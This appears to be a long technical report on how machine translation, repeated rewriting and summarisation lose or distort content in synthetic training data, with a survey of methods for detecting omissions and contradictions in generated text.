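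Small models are more likely to write in the wrong language or fail to translate at all, for example by answering a question instead of translating it. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, translated English sentences into five languages with Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The four-billion-parameter version failed in one of these ways in 2.4% to 7.5% of cases. When the prompt also described the audience and tone, it failed in 4.8% to 45.5% of cases. The failure rate was highest for Javanese, where the model often wrote Indonesian. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions stayed under 0.6% with either prompt. A developer who uses a small model to save money can therefore get more failed translations by describing the audience and tone.

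### Instructions, code and answer options

A model trained to follow requests may follow the requests in post-training data instead of translating them. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *IndicIFEval* when they translated IFEval, an English test of instructions that a program can check, into 14 South Asian languages. They were translating a test, but developers translate the same kind of requests for training.

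Jayakumar and colleagues found that words such as "summarize" could lead the translation model to carry out the task, especially if a line break followed the instruction. One English prompt asks for a summary of a passage about quantum entanglement in fewer than four sentences. The Hindi output starts with the passage and omits the request. If a training example lost its request this way, the student would be trained on a passage followed by a summary, with no instruction to summarize.

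Other requests lose their sense when translated correctly. "Answer in capital letters" means nothing in Hindi, whose script has no capitals. One prompt requires the words "mom" and "mother", but the Hindi version lists the same word twice. Another requires the answer to end with a set English phrase and nothing after the word "with". The Hindi phrase doesn't contain the word for "with", so the instruction can't be followed. Limits on the number of sentences or paragraphs may not carry over either, and a rule about the first word of an answer can conflict with the new language's word order. A prompt can also mix languages on purpose. One calls for a German translation that avoids the word "heute" (today), but the translator turned "heute" into Hindi, so the rule no longer restricts the German text.

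Other errors arise when a pipeline translates parts of an example separately. Jayakumar and colleagues found that the keyword "cook", translated alone, came out as the word for a chef where the prompt meant the activity. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes translating English conversations into Welsh, with each request translated independently of its answer. Suppose a user asks what bark is for and the answer is about trees. A translator given only the question may choose the word for a dog's bark, so the question and answer no longer match even though each is a reasonable translation.

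To prevent such mismatches, Jayakumar and colleagues translated each keyword first, inserted it into the English prompt and then translated the whole prompt. They also reworded or dropped prompts that caused trouble, which reduced the set from 541 to 490. Native speakers still rejected 50 of the 490 Assamese translations but none of the Malayalam ones, and they corrected between 5 and 61 of the 200 keywords, depending on the language. Each language had only one checker, who was told to overlook small grammatical mistakes. Few pipelines could do this much manual work on hundreds of thousands of examples.

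Translation can make different answers to a multiple-choice question identical. In one of Thellmann and colleagues' examples, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became the same in Slovene. In formal logic questions, the dot that stands for "and" became a hyphen. The Romanian translation of a problem about the price of nuts changed pounds to kilograms but kept the prices. If the worked answer still uses the original unit, the student model learns from a calculation that doesn't fit the question.

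Developers often instruct the generator to leave such material unchanged, as in the Welsh pipeline's prompt, which covers code, web addresses, markup tags and formulas. Users' own writing is also hard to translate. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports slightly lower quality than usual for translations of real user prompts into 12 European languages, because the prompts contained code and non-standard language.

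Even an accurate translation can carry over unwanted content from the source. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model that frequently identified itself as Qwen, a different company's model, because responses in the English source data did. The Welsh project avoided this by deleting 64,157 examples in which a model described its own identity.

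NVIDIA's safety data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives a rough idea of how many instruction examples are mistranslated. The company translated requests and answers into six widely spoken languages, translated them back into English and discarded those that scored too low for similarity to the original. This removed about 10–15% of the examples in each language. The share of bad translations could be lower, since the translation back into English may have introduced some of the differences, or higher, since a small change in meaning may not lower the score much.

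### Literal translation

A translation can avoid all these errors and still follow the source too closely. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this form of translationese in translations of 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The documents included news stories, Wikipedia entries, scientific papers and posts from the question-and-answer site Quora. Five models translated them, including GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of ALMA, a model specialised in translation. Some of the GPT models also translated with prompts that asked for natural language.

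Three expert translators marked every passage in which the wording or sentence structure was unnaturally literal. Li and colleagues counted a document as affected if the experts had marked more than 20% of its text. They found that 45.0% of the translations into Chinese and 51.1% of those into English were affected. The Chinese figures ranged from 36% for the larger ALMA model to 76% for Mistral 7B. Sentence structure was a more common problem than word choice. In one phrase-level example, a model wrote that cats "suffer" night blindness with a Chinese verb that speakers don't normally use for illness. In another, a model translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life".

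This is surprising, since the models had read huge amounts of natural Chinese and English in pretraining. Li and colleagues trace the problem to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to translate from example pairs. They had the experts examine 500 pairs from ALMA's training set, which came from standard translation tests. More than 20% of the text was unnaturally literal in 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs. A model trained on such pairs may learn to stay close to the source's wording.

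Their prompting experiments support this account. Asking GPT-4 for a natural translation did not reliably help, and in one comparison the affected share rose from 50% to 53%. Asking it to polish its own finished translation cut the share from 43% to 25%, which suggests that the model could write more naturally when the task was editing.

Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 polish the reference translations in a training set of 31,621 pairs, and trained two small models on the result. To measure naturalness, they used perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it is

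$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after the ones before it. "Gain more quality of life" has a perplexity of 620.5 and "improve the quality of life" only 27.6. Training on polished references lowered perplexity in both language directions. The experts agreed with the measure: when they ranked the output of three versions of one model from best to worst, the version trained on polished text averaged 1.4 for Chinese and 1.7 for English, against 2.3 in both cases for ordinary training. Training on translations that GPT-4 had written directly, without polishing, brought little improvement in naturalness. Discarding the 20% of training pairs with the highest perplexity also helped.

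These results are good evidence that training examples contribute to literal translation, but they don't rule out other sources, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues did not test. The translation systems in the study also date from 2023 and 2024. Perplexity is a biased measure too, because familiar wording scores better and an unusual but accurate phrase can score badly.

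Translation can also lose tone. English has one word for "you", so a translator into French must choose between the formal *vous* and the familiar *tu*. In the study by Merx and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter model translated "I am glad that you agree" with *vous* when the prompt gave it only that sentence, although the line came from a chat between friends. When the prompt also described the situation, the model used *tu*. Standard quality ratings can miss this problem. One native speaker gave a Khmer translation 100 out of 100 for meaning but 50 for fit, because the tone was too harsh.

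### Smaller languages and the direction of translation

Models translate a language worse when they have less text in it to learn from, and they usually do worse translating into such a language than out of it. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, measured both effects while building a family of translation models at Meta for more than 1,600 languages. The table shows scores for GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest general-purpose model they tested, and for one of their own models. The score, ChrF++, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short sequences of letters and words, with 100 for a perfect match.

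| Text available in the language | GPT-OSS 120B, into English | GPT-OSS 120B, from English | OMT-LLaMA 8B, into English | OMT-LLaMA 8B, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Middle | 49.9 | 43.7 | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| Low | 33.6 | 26.0 | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 25.4 | 16.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| None | 24.3 | 13.4 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

For well-supported languages, GPT-OSS does about as well translating into the language as out of it, and it scored higher than any other system when translating into these languages. The gap between the two directions grows as text in a language becomes scarcer. Overlap scores aren't strictly comparable between target languages, because spelling and word length affect them, so the effect of direction needs separate evidence, such as human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the strongest existing systems averaged 2.69 when translating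 from a poorly supported language into a well-supported one, and 1.61 in the opposite direction. Meta's models averaged 3.26 and 2.99 respectively.

Models translate from poorly supported languages into English better than the reverse, probably because they can often work out the gist of a sentence from related languages and familiar names, but need the right words and grammar to write one. When Alastruey and colleagues translated Bible text from English into 1,560 languages, the output of existing systems was close to random for all but the best 300 to 400. All the models tended to write in the wrong language. For translation into English, the team estimated that its best model conveyed the core meaning most of the time for 440 languages, twice as many as an earlier Meta system. Hugging Face's FineTranslations draws on more than 500 languages, so its English text from the least supported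 ones probably contains many serious errors.

Developers have the most to gain from translating into small languages, but the best systems often don't cover them. Before building the MultiSynt/MT corpus, Idahl and colleagues ran a small blind test in seven languages, and Tower+, a language model tuned for translation, came first in all of them. Four general-purpose language models scored well below it, about level with the much smaller OPUS-MT systems. But the corpus has Tower+ translations for only some of its languages. For Basque, Irish, Icelandic, Maltese and Albanian, the team used small systems that translate one sentence at a time, and the blind test included none of those five languages. Human annotators also agree least about errors in languages with little text, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, so error counts are least reliable where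 errors are probably most common.

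## What happens when a text is rewritten or translated several times?

Training text often goes through more than one model before a student trains on it. Some developers plan this. Wang and colleagues summarised English pages and then translated the summaries, and NVIDIA translated foreign pages into English and then rewrote the best of them. It also happens when a developer reuses a dataset that already contains model output. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), researchers translated a sample of Nemotron-CC into 36 languages, producing 2.3 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC includes pages that NVIDIA had already rephrased, so any of those pages in the sample have gone through two models. A developer who paraphrased the translations would add a third pass.

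### Machine translations and AI text already on the web

A chain of translations can also begin before anyone collects the page. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped sentences from web crawls into sets that were translations of one another. The sets contained 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of those sentences belonged to sets spanning three or more languages. That percentage counts only sentences that had a counterpart in another language, which were 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French ones.

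The evidence that machines wrote many of these translations is indirect but fairly strong. Sentences that existed in two languages had an average quality estimation score of 74.5, compared with 68.3 for those in eight or more, which suggests automatic translation on a large scale. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text had versions in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in smaller languages. Their crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

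In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the pages labelled Yiddish in mC4, a multilingual web dataset published in 2021. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations. The team recognised these mainly by web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of a site. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, and 42.2% were genuine Yiddish from sources the team knew.

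A new figure for the whole web would be hard to produce, because fluent machine translation is hard to recognise. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 whether a person or a machine had translated a sentence. With English sentences, the models identified between 14% and 30% of the machine translations. On EU legal texts they did worse than chance. GPT-5 labelled 20% of the machine translations as machine-made, compared with 26% of the human ones. Smaller classifiers trained for the task did well on translation systems they had seen in training and much worse on new ones. Poor translations were easier to detect than good ones, so a filter of this kind will tend to leave the most fluent machine translations in the data.

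*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Both used the detector Open Pangram, but the higher estimate corrects for the detector's errors and for the mix of pages in the sample. Neither figure separates translations from other AI text. A developer who rewrites recent web pages is often unknowingly reworking text that AI has already written or edited.

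### Multiplying the losses

The simplest model of a chain multiplies the shares that each pass keeps. If pass $i$ keeps a share $r_i$ of the key points it receives, then after $n$ passes the share left is

$$s_n = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

Suppose a summary keeps 80% of a page's key points, and a translation and a paraphrase each keep 95% of the points they receive. Then $0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.722$, so about 72% remain. The order of the passes does not change the total, and the summary causes most of the loss.

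Multiplying the rates gives the correct result on average if the developer measures each rate on the text that reaches that pass. Usually a developer has tested each generator separately, on ordinary documents, and has to assume that the losses are independent. In this example, 80% of the points survive if the later passes drop only points that the summary would have dropped anyway, and 70% survive if they drop entirely different ones. Even fewer can survive if a generator does worse on condensed text than on the original, for example because the summary removed the noun that a pronoun stands for.

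The losses from successive passes probably overlap a good deal, because models tend to agree on what matters. For example, a page might have 75 main points, which every pass keeps, and 25 minor details, each of which a pass keeps with a probability of one in five. On average, the first pass would leave 80 points, the second 76 and the third about 75. A developer who saw the first pass keep 80% and assumed that each pass loses points independently would expect only 51% to remain after three. The second pass keeps 95% of the points it receives, even with the same generator, because the first has already removed most of the minor details.

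The formula covers only omissions. If the first pass adds an unsupported claim, that claim becomes part of the source for the second pass, and a perfectly faithful second generator will reproduce it. Each pass can therefore score well against its own input while the final text disagrees with the original page.

### Which details survive

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash to test what survives. Each call received only the previous output and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers tracked 26 details in the article and repeated the chain 100 times.

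On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived 100 passes. Almost all the loss happened in the first 20 passes, after which the number stayed near nine. If every detail had the same chance of being lost in each pass, a rate that left nine after 20 passes would leave almost none after 100. Some details were evidently much more likely to survive than others.

The name of the city survived in every chain and the name of the city council in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time and the 6–3 vote 30%. Half of the percentages, quotations and durations were gone after one to three passes, and half of the hedges and the claims made by people in the article were gone after one. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that tentative statements may reach the end of a chain without their qualifications. This probably happens, but many of the hedges may have disappeared together with the claims they qualified.

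The final texts were about 50 words long, which leaves little room for 26 details. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader, the average number of details only rose from 8.7 to 8.8, so rewriting did not recover the missing content. The experiment on details used one invented article and one model, with an instruction that encouraged cutting. It tested repeated summarising, and a chain of careful paraphrases should lose less.

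### Drift towards a preferred style

Models push texts in particular directions, whereas independent losses would only wear them down. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts on artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 passes, the texts had converged from both directions on a score of about 4.4, and the range had shrunk by 87.5%. Researchers call such an end point an attractor.

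Drift can also remove the signs that people disagree. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran the same kind of chain on a balanced text about data privacy that presented three views, with phrases such as "some observers suggest". By the end, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, counting a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared. The share of texts that acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. A model's ratings indicated that the texts had moved from presenting views that people hold towards offering an analytical framework. A student model trained on the final version gets a list of considerations with much less of the disagreement behind it.

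The prompt affects how much a chain drifts. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts along chains, and found that open-ended instructions pulled these properties towards attractors more strongly than narrow ones did. By that logic, a prompt asking for an "improved" page should cause more drift than one asking for a paraphrase.

Belem and colleagues measured how certainty changed over five successive paraphrases, comparing each with the original sentence. In scientific sentences, most changes happened in the first pass. In radiology sentences, the increases continued after the first pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. If each pass had independently strengthened a fifth of the sentences that were still unchanged, the total would have been 67%, so here too the passes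 tended to change the same sentences. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones. This gives a model more hedges to remove, but Belem and colleagues did not establish that it caused the continued increases.

Translation seems to have a similar effect. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) describes putting 600 BBC News articles through 12 round trips, each into another language and back, in 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges became rarer, while factive markers (words such as "reveal" that treat a claim as true) and evidential markers (which point to a source or to evidence) became more common. The style grew more formal, with fewer active verbs and more nouns made from verbs, so that "the council decided" might become "the council's decision". Passive sentences that say who acted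 declined disproportionately, and if "the plan was rejected by doctors" loses "by doctors", the reader no longer knows who rejected the plan.

### Chains of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured how facts change when models translate a text back and forth. They took 150 documents each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, all 100 to 200 words long. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each translated every document from English into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged what share of the claims in the English output were supported by the original. This measure catches contradictions and additions but not omissions.

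On the news articles, factual accuracy fell four to six times as fast with translation through Thai as through French. German and Dutch were close to French, while Vietnamese and Chinese lay in between. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell faster in some languages because the models had seen less text in them. Similarity to English could also explain the pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

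One news item changed almost completely when it was repeatedly translated into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to £50,000". After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion. The driver, the lorry and the fine had disappeared, but the number 50,000 remained, so a check for matching figures would have passed a story that was almost entirely false.

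Mixing languages did more damage. When each round went through both French and Thai, with Llama and Mistral taking turns at random, the original supported only 6.3% of the claims after ten rounds, or 30 translations. With four intermediate languages, the figure was 5.4%. Through French, using both models did slightly worse than using either one alone, while through Thai it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. The accuracy of a chain therefore depends heavily on its weaker model.

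Mohamed and colleagues also ran chains of paraphrases on 30 news articles. The wording quickly moved away from the original, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 passes.

### Settling down or continuing to change

A chain whose wording keeps changing can still preserve the facts, and one that has settled can have settled on a mistake. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, studied the wording itself. They treat the chain as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In their notation

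$$s^{(t+1)} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s^{(t)})$$

where $s^{(t)}$ is the sentence after $t$ passes and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each possible output for a fixed model, prompt and temperature. The process has no memory of the original sentence, so a later pass can restore a lost detail only by a lucky guess.

Geng and colleagues took the first sentences of 450 documents and had models rephrase each one 50 times in succession. When a model always chose the most probable word, most chains of rephrasings soon entered a short loop. Qwen2.5, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When GPT-4o mini chose its words partly at random, chains produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 passes, and 104 to 163 in 500. In at least 66% of the 500-pass chains, the last 50 passes still produced new sentences. Only 5% to 11%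 had settled into three or fewer versions.

Randomness had a similar effect on factual accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues report that when Llama repeatedly translated text into French and back at a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1.0, it kept falling.

### From a hundred passes to three

| Study | What one pass did | Passes | Starting text |
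|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrased | 5 | Single sentences |
| *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* | Translated into another language and back | 12 | News articles |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Translated into one or more languages and back, or paraphrased | 100 | 100 to 200 words |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Relayed the important parts | 100 | Short texts, including a 195-word article |
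| Geng and colleagues | Rephrased, or translated and back | 50 to 500 | Mostly single sentences |

Pipelines usually have two or three passes, so the state of a text after 100 passes is a poor guide to training data. The first few passes of each experiment are more relevant, and several of the losses happen there. Hedges and quotations had half-lives of one to three passes in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, and the certainty of scientific sentences changed mostly in the first paraphrase. A developer therefore can't assume that a two-step pipeline is too short for these effects. Belem and colleagues' experiment is the closest in length, and its result for radiology sentences after three passes would fall somewhere between those for the first and fifth passes.

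In other ways the experiments are harsher than a pipeline. They repeat one instruction with no filter between passes. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts every time, whereas a pipeline typically summarises once. A round trip is two translations, while most pipelines translate in one direction only. The translation experiment also used models from 2023 and 2024 with only seven to nine billion parameters. Pipelines use small models too, but newer ones, which their developers may have trained for faithfulness.

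The starting texts, however, were much easier than real web pages. None was longer than a few paragraphs, and models lose more when the input is long. The experiments therefore probably overstate the effect of repetition and understate how much information is lost in a single pass.

### Model collapse

All these experiments keep the generator fixed and change only the text. In model collapse, the models change too, because each new one trains on text that the previous one wrote. Geng and colleagues distinguish the two processes, and credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with showing that repeated training on model output can make models lose parts of the original range of text.

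Rare material is the most likely to be lost. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents that model A writes mentions a certain craft, and model B trains on 1,000 of A's documents. The chance that none of them mentions the craft is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, B has no example to learn from, and neither does a model C that trains only on B's output. Errors also accumulate, because C learns B's mistakes along with those B learned from A. Researchers dispute how severe the effect is in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the worst results depend on strong assumptions. Mixing in original text reduces the damage.

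Rewriting offers some protection, because every output starts from a source document. A page about the rare craft stays in the dataset even if the generator drops some details, as long as it keeps the subject. But if developers train their next generator on crawls full of rewritten pages, it may learn to write with fewer hedges and attributions, and then remove more of both from the pages it rewrites.

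## How can missing or altered content in a summary be detected?

A developer can detect missing or altered content by measuring recall, the share $s$ of the source's key points that the output supports. Recall falls when the generator omits or alters a key point. It can't detect additions, so the developer also needs precision, the share of the output's claims that the source supports.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{output claims that the source supports}}{\text{all output claims}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{key points that the output supports}}{\text{all key points}}$$

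In an invented example, a source reports that a trial of 212 adults found fewer relapses at six months among people taking a drug. The researchers call the effect tentative and saw none in patients over 65. A language model summarises this as "A trial of 212 adults found that the drug cuts relapse, including in older patients."

| Key point in the source | Verdict on the output |
|---|---|
| The trial had 212 participants | Supported |
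| The participants were adults | Supported |
| People taking the drug had fewer relapses | Supported |
| The researchers measured this at six months | Omitted |
| The authors call the effect tentative | Omitted |
| The drug had no effect in patients over 65 | Contradicted |

Recall is three out of six, or 50%. The output makes four claims: the trial had 212 participants, they were adults, the drug cuts relapse, and it does so in older patients. The source supports all but the last, so precision is 75%.

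If the generator had stopped after the word "relapse", precision would have risen to 100%, because the source supports every remaining claim. Recall would have stayed at 50%, because the summary would omit the point about patients over 65 instead of contradicting it. A tool that measures only precision would give this summary a perfect score, although it leaves out the follow-up period, the authors' doubts and the group in whom the drug had no effect.

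Many tools measure only precision. The faithfulness score in *Ragas* (2023), for example, splits an answer into statements and rates how well the source material supports them. Such scores also tend to fall as outputs get longer, as *TrueBrief* (2026) found for summaries. That paper therefore ranks models by the average of a faithfulness score and a completeness score. Precision and recall are more useful when reported separately, because the drug summary's average of 62.5% is the same as that of an output with perfect recall and 25% precision, which would be mostly invented.

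### Listing key points and checking each one

*LONG2RAG* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that Yu and Xiong used to check 30,000 rewritten web pages. A language model lists the key points of the source in several rounds, each time prompted to look for points it overlooked before, and then merges duplicates. An evaluator model judges whether the output supports each key point, one at a time, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral". Qi and colleagues count only the "yes" answers. Yu and Xiong also separate omissions from contradictions, so a developer can tell whether a student model would miss a fact or learn a false one.

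Both steps worked fairly well in tests. For the documents behind ten questions, the extractor found 98.5% of the key points that people had identified. GPT-4o, the evaluator, was right in 87% of 180 sampled verdicts. The score depends on the evaluator, however. When Qi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the more lenient Llama 3 70B, the recall of one set of answers rose from 57.9% to 66.3%, though the ranking of the nine models compared hardly changed. A developer can therefore use this method to compare generators under one evaluator, but not to compare scores from different evaluators.

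A partly covered key point also gets the same failing verdict as a missing one. For example, one key point in the study named five terms that musicians need to know when licensing music, and the answer covered only some of them. Another listed specific ways to analyse an income statement, but the answer included only the general advice to analyse it.

Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. Qi and colleagues define a key point by whether it helps to answer a particular question, but a web page in a rewriting pipeline comes with no question, so the extractor has to decide what matters. Models don't agree much on this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of the same medical details, and their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect). A different pair of models reached 0.66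 with a written rubric.

A model can also learn from experts which content a summary should include. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include. The method then flags important sentences that a generated summary doesn't cover. When two doctors reviewed 25 hospital admissions, the flags included an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one doctor confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline built entirely on a language model. The approach needs a large stock of expert summaries, which doesn't exist for most web pages.

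If the extractor misses a point, no later step can detect its loss. Suppose it never lists "the authors call the effect tentative" for the drug trial. The list then has five points instead of six, the output still supports three, and recall rises from 50% to 60% even though the generator dropped the hedge. This failure is realistic because the extractor is also a language model condensing a text, and models often lose hedges when they do that. An extractor could also fold the hedge into a point such as "the drug may reduce relapses", and a lenient evaluator would probably accept "the drug cuts relapse" as support. Prompting the extractor to list hedges, exceptions and the holders of opinions as separate points should reduce the risk.

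### Splitting the output into claims

Precision checks often use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely a first text is to support a second. To measure precision, the developer puts the source first and a claim from the output second. To measure recall, the developer puts the output first and a key point second.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) applies the first arrangement to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. A small entailment model compares each sentence of a summary with the trial record, and the faithfulness score is the share of sentences with a support probability above 0.5. Omissions do not affect this score. Scoring whole sentences is also imprecise. The drug summary is one sentence with three correct claims and one false one, so it can only pass or fail as a whole.

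Splitting sentences into single claims solves that problem and creates another, because a claim such as "it had no effect in them" means nothing on its own. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, therefore have a language model rewrite every claim so that it makes sense alone. Their method does this for both texts, removes irrelevant claims and tests pairs of claims for entailment to find source facts that the output lacks. With $m$ claims from the output and $n$ from the source, the number of tests is

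$$2mn + n(n-1)$$

The drug example, with four output claims and six key points, needs 78 tests. A page with 60 key points and a rewrite with 40 claims would need 8,340. Even with so many tests, the method's lists of covered and missing facts were fully correct in only 48% of the 50 cases that Dejl and colleagues checked by hand. They think the main reason for the errors is that the model judges each pair of claims without the surrounding text.

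Small entailment classifiers also struggle with omissions. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version includes a fact that the other omits. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random summary with the omission as more suspect than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. An entailment classifier that looked for the fact in the summary reached 0.640, the best of eight existing approaches. The classifiers' training data may be partly responsible, since *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that standard entailment datasets transfer poorly to summaries.

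Larger models can make fewer errors when judging whether a summary is faithful. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language models' verdicts on 492 summary sentences with an annotator's labels of faithful or unfaithful. Qwen3 32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 28.6%. These errors add up over a document. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound sentences, it has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of passing every sentence of a sound ten-sentence rewrite. A developer who discards any document with a rejected sentence would then lose about two thirds of the good ones.

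*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses GPT-4o to check summaries for both unfaithful and missing content. The model labels each summary sentence as faithful or not, then goes through a list of key facts and records which summary sentence, if any, contains each one.

### Asking the same questions of both texts

Another approach compares answers to questions about the texts instead of comparing claims. In the version by Dejl and colleagues, a language model writes questions about the content of both texts, drops irrelevant or repeated ones, and answers the rest from each text separately. A comparison step then labels each pair of answers as equivalent, contradictory or unrelated, or notes that one implies the other.

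For the drug trial, the question "When did the researchers measure relapses?" gets "at six months" from the source and no answer from the output, which reveals an omission. "Does the drug help patients over 65?" gets "no" from the source and "yes" from the output, which reveals a contradiction. The method needs fewer comparisons than claim-by-claim entailment because it only compares answers to the same question, and it lets the model read each text as a whole. In the check of 50 cases, 66% of the method's outputs were fully correct. The method was less sensitive to the choice of model than asking for missing facts directly.

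Question-based checks miss changes that no question covers. A lost hedge can go unnoticed, as it can in key-point checks, because "How sure were the authors?" is a less obvious question than "How many people took part?" Numbers also need care, and Dejl and colleagues gave their comparison step a unit converter because the models were poor at comparing quantities in different units.

A simpler variant checks only whether a text answers the questions. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) measures coverage this way, using a model to grade how well a text answers a set of sub-questions. This is a reasonable test for missing content, but it can overlook altered content. The drug summary, for example, answers the question about older patients incorrectly, and a grader without the source cannot detect the error.

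### Measuring similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) uses embeddings to score completeness. For each source sentence $c_i$, it finds the most similar output sentence $a_j$, and then takes the average over all $n$ source sentences:

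$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\mathrm{sim}(c_i, a_j)$$

BERTScore applies the same idea to individual tokens and matches them in both directions. It needs no list of facts and runs on a small model, which makes it practical for large datasets. Yu and Xiong used a 350-million-parameter BERTScore model while training their generator, and rewarded every rewrite that scored at least 0.65. They chose this threshold because about two thirds of the rewrites from simple prompting already reached it. The threshold therefore reflects ordinary rewrites, and nobody had measured how much content a rewrite with a score of 0.65 has lost.

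Similarity scores are a weak test of facts because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. "The drug helped patients over 65" and "the drug never helped patients over 65" differ by one word and will have similar embeddings. The scores are even less sensitive in long texts. If a rewrite of a 1,000-token page drops "tentative", and the closest remaining word has a similarity of 0.5 to it, the average over the source tokens falls by only 0.0005. In the test by Karkehabadi and colleagues, a detector based on embeddings scored 0.501, no better than guessing. They did not test BERTScore, though it shares the weakness. Similarity scores are better suited to detecting gross failures, such as a refusal or a rewrite on the wrong topic.

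### Asking a language model to judge

The most direct method is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask it what is wrong. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes from medical consultations, because companies now sell tools that draft such notes from a recording. They took an accurate note and made a flawed copy by removing, adding or altering one fact. A GPT-family model judged the notes under eight designs, which varied in what it had to check, how it answered and how many times it ran.

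The first test measured how often the judge scored the flawed copy below the intact one, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%. The eight designs reached 79–94% for added or altered content but 50–63% for omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues found a similar result with a different model and different texts. Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.552, just above chance, when it judged meeting summaries for omissions.

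Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge having text to examine when a note gives a wrong dose, but none when it leaves out an allergy. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and running an automatic prompt optimiser made little difference. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

The table shows how often each method flagged a note when it had no intact copy for comparison, as in real use.

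| Method | Notes with an omission | Complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge checks support, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge checks support and completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
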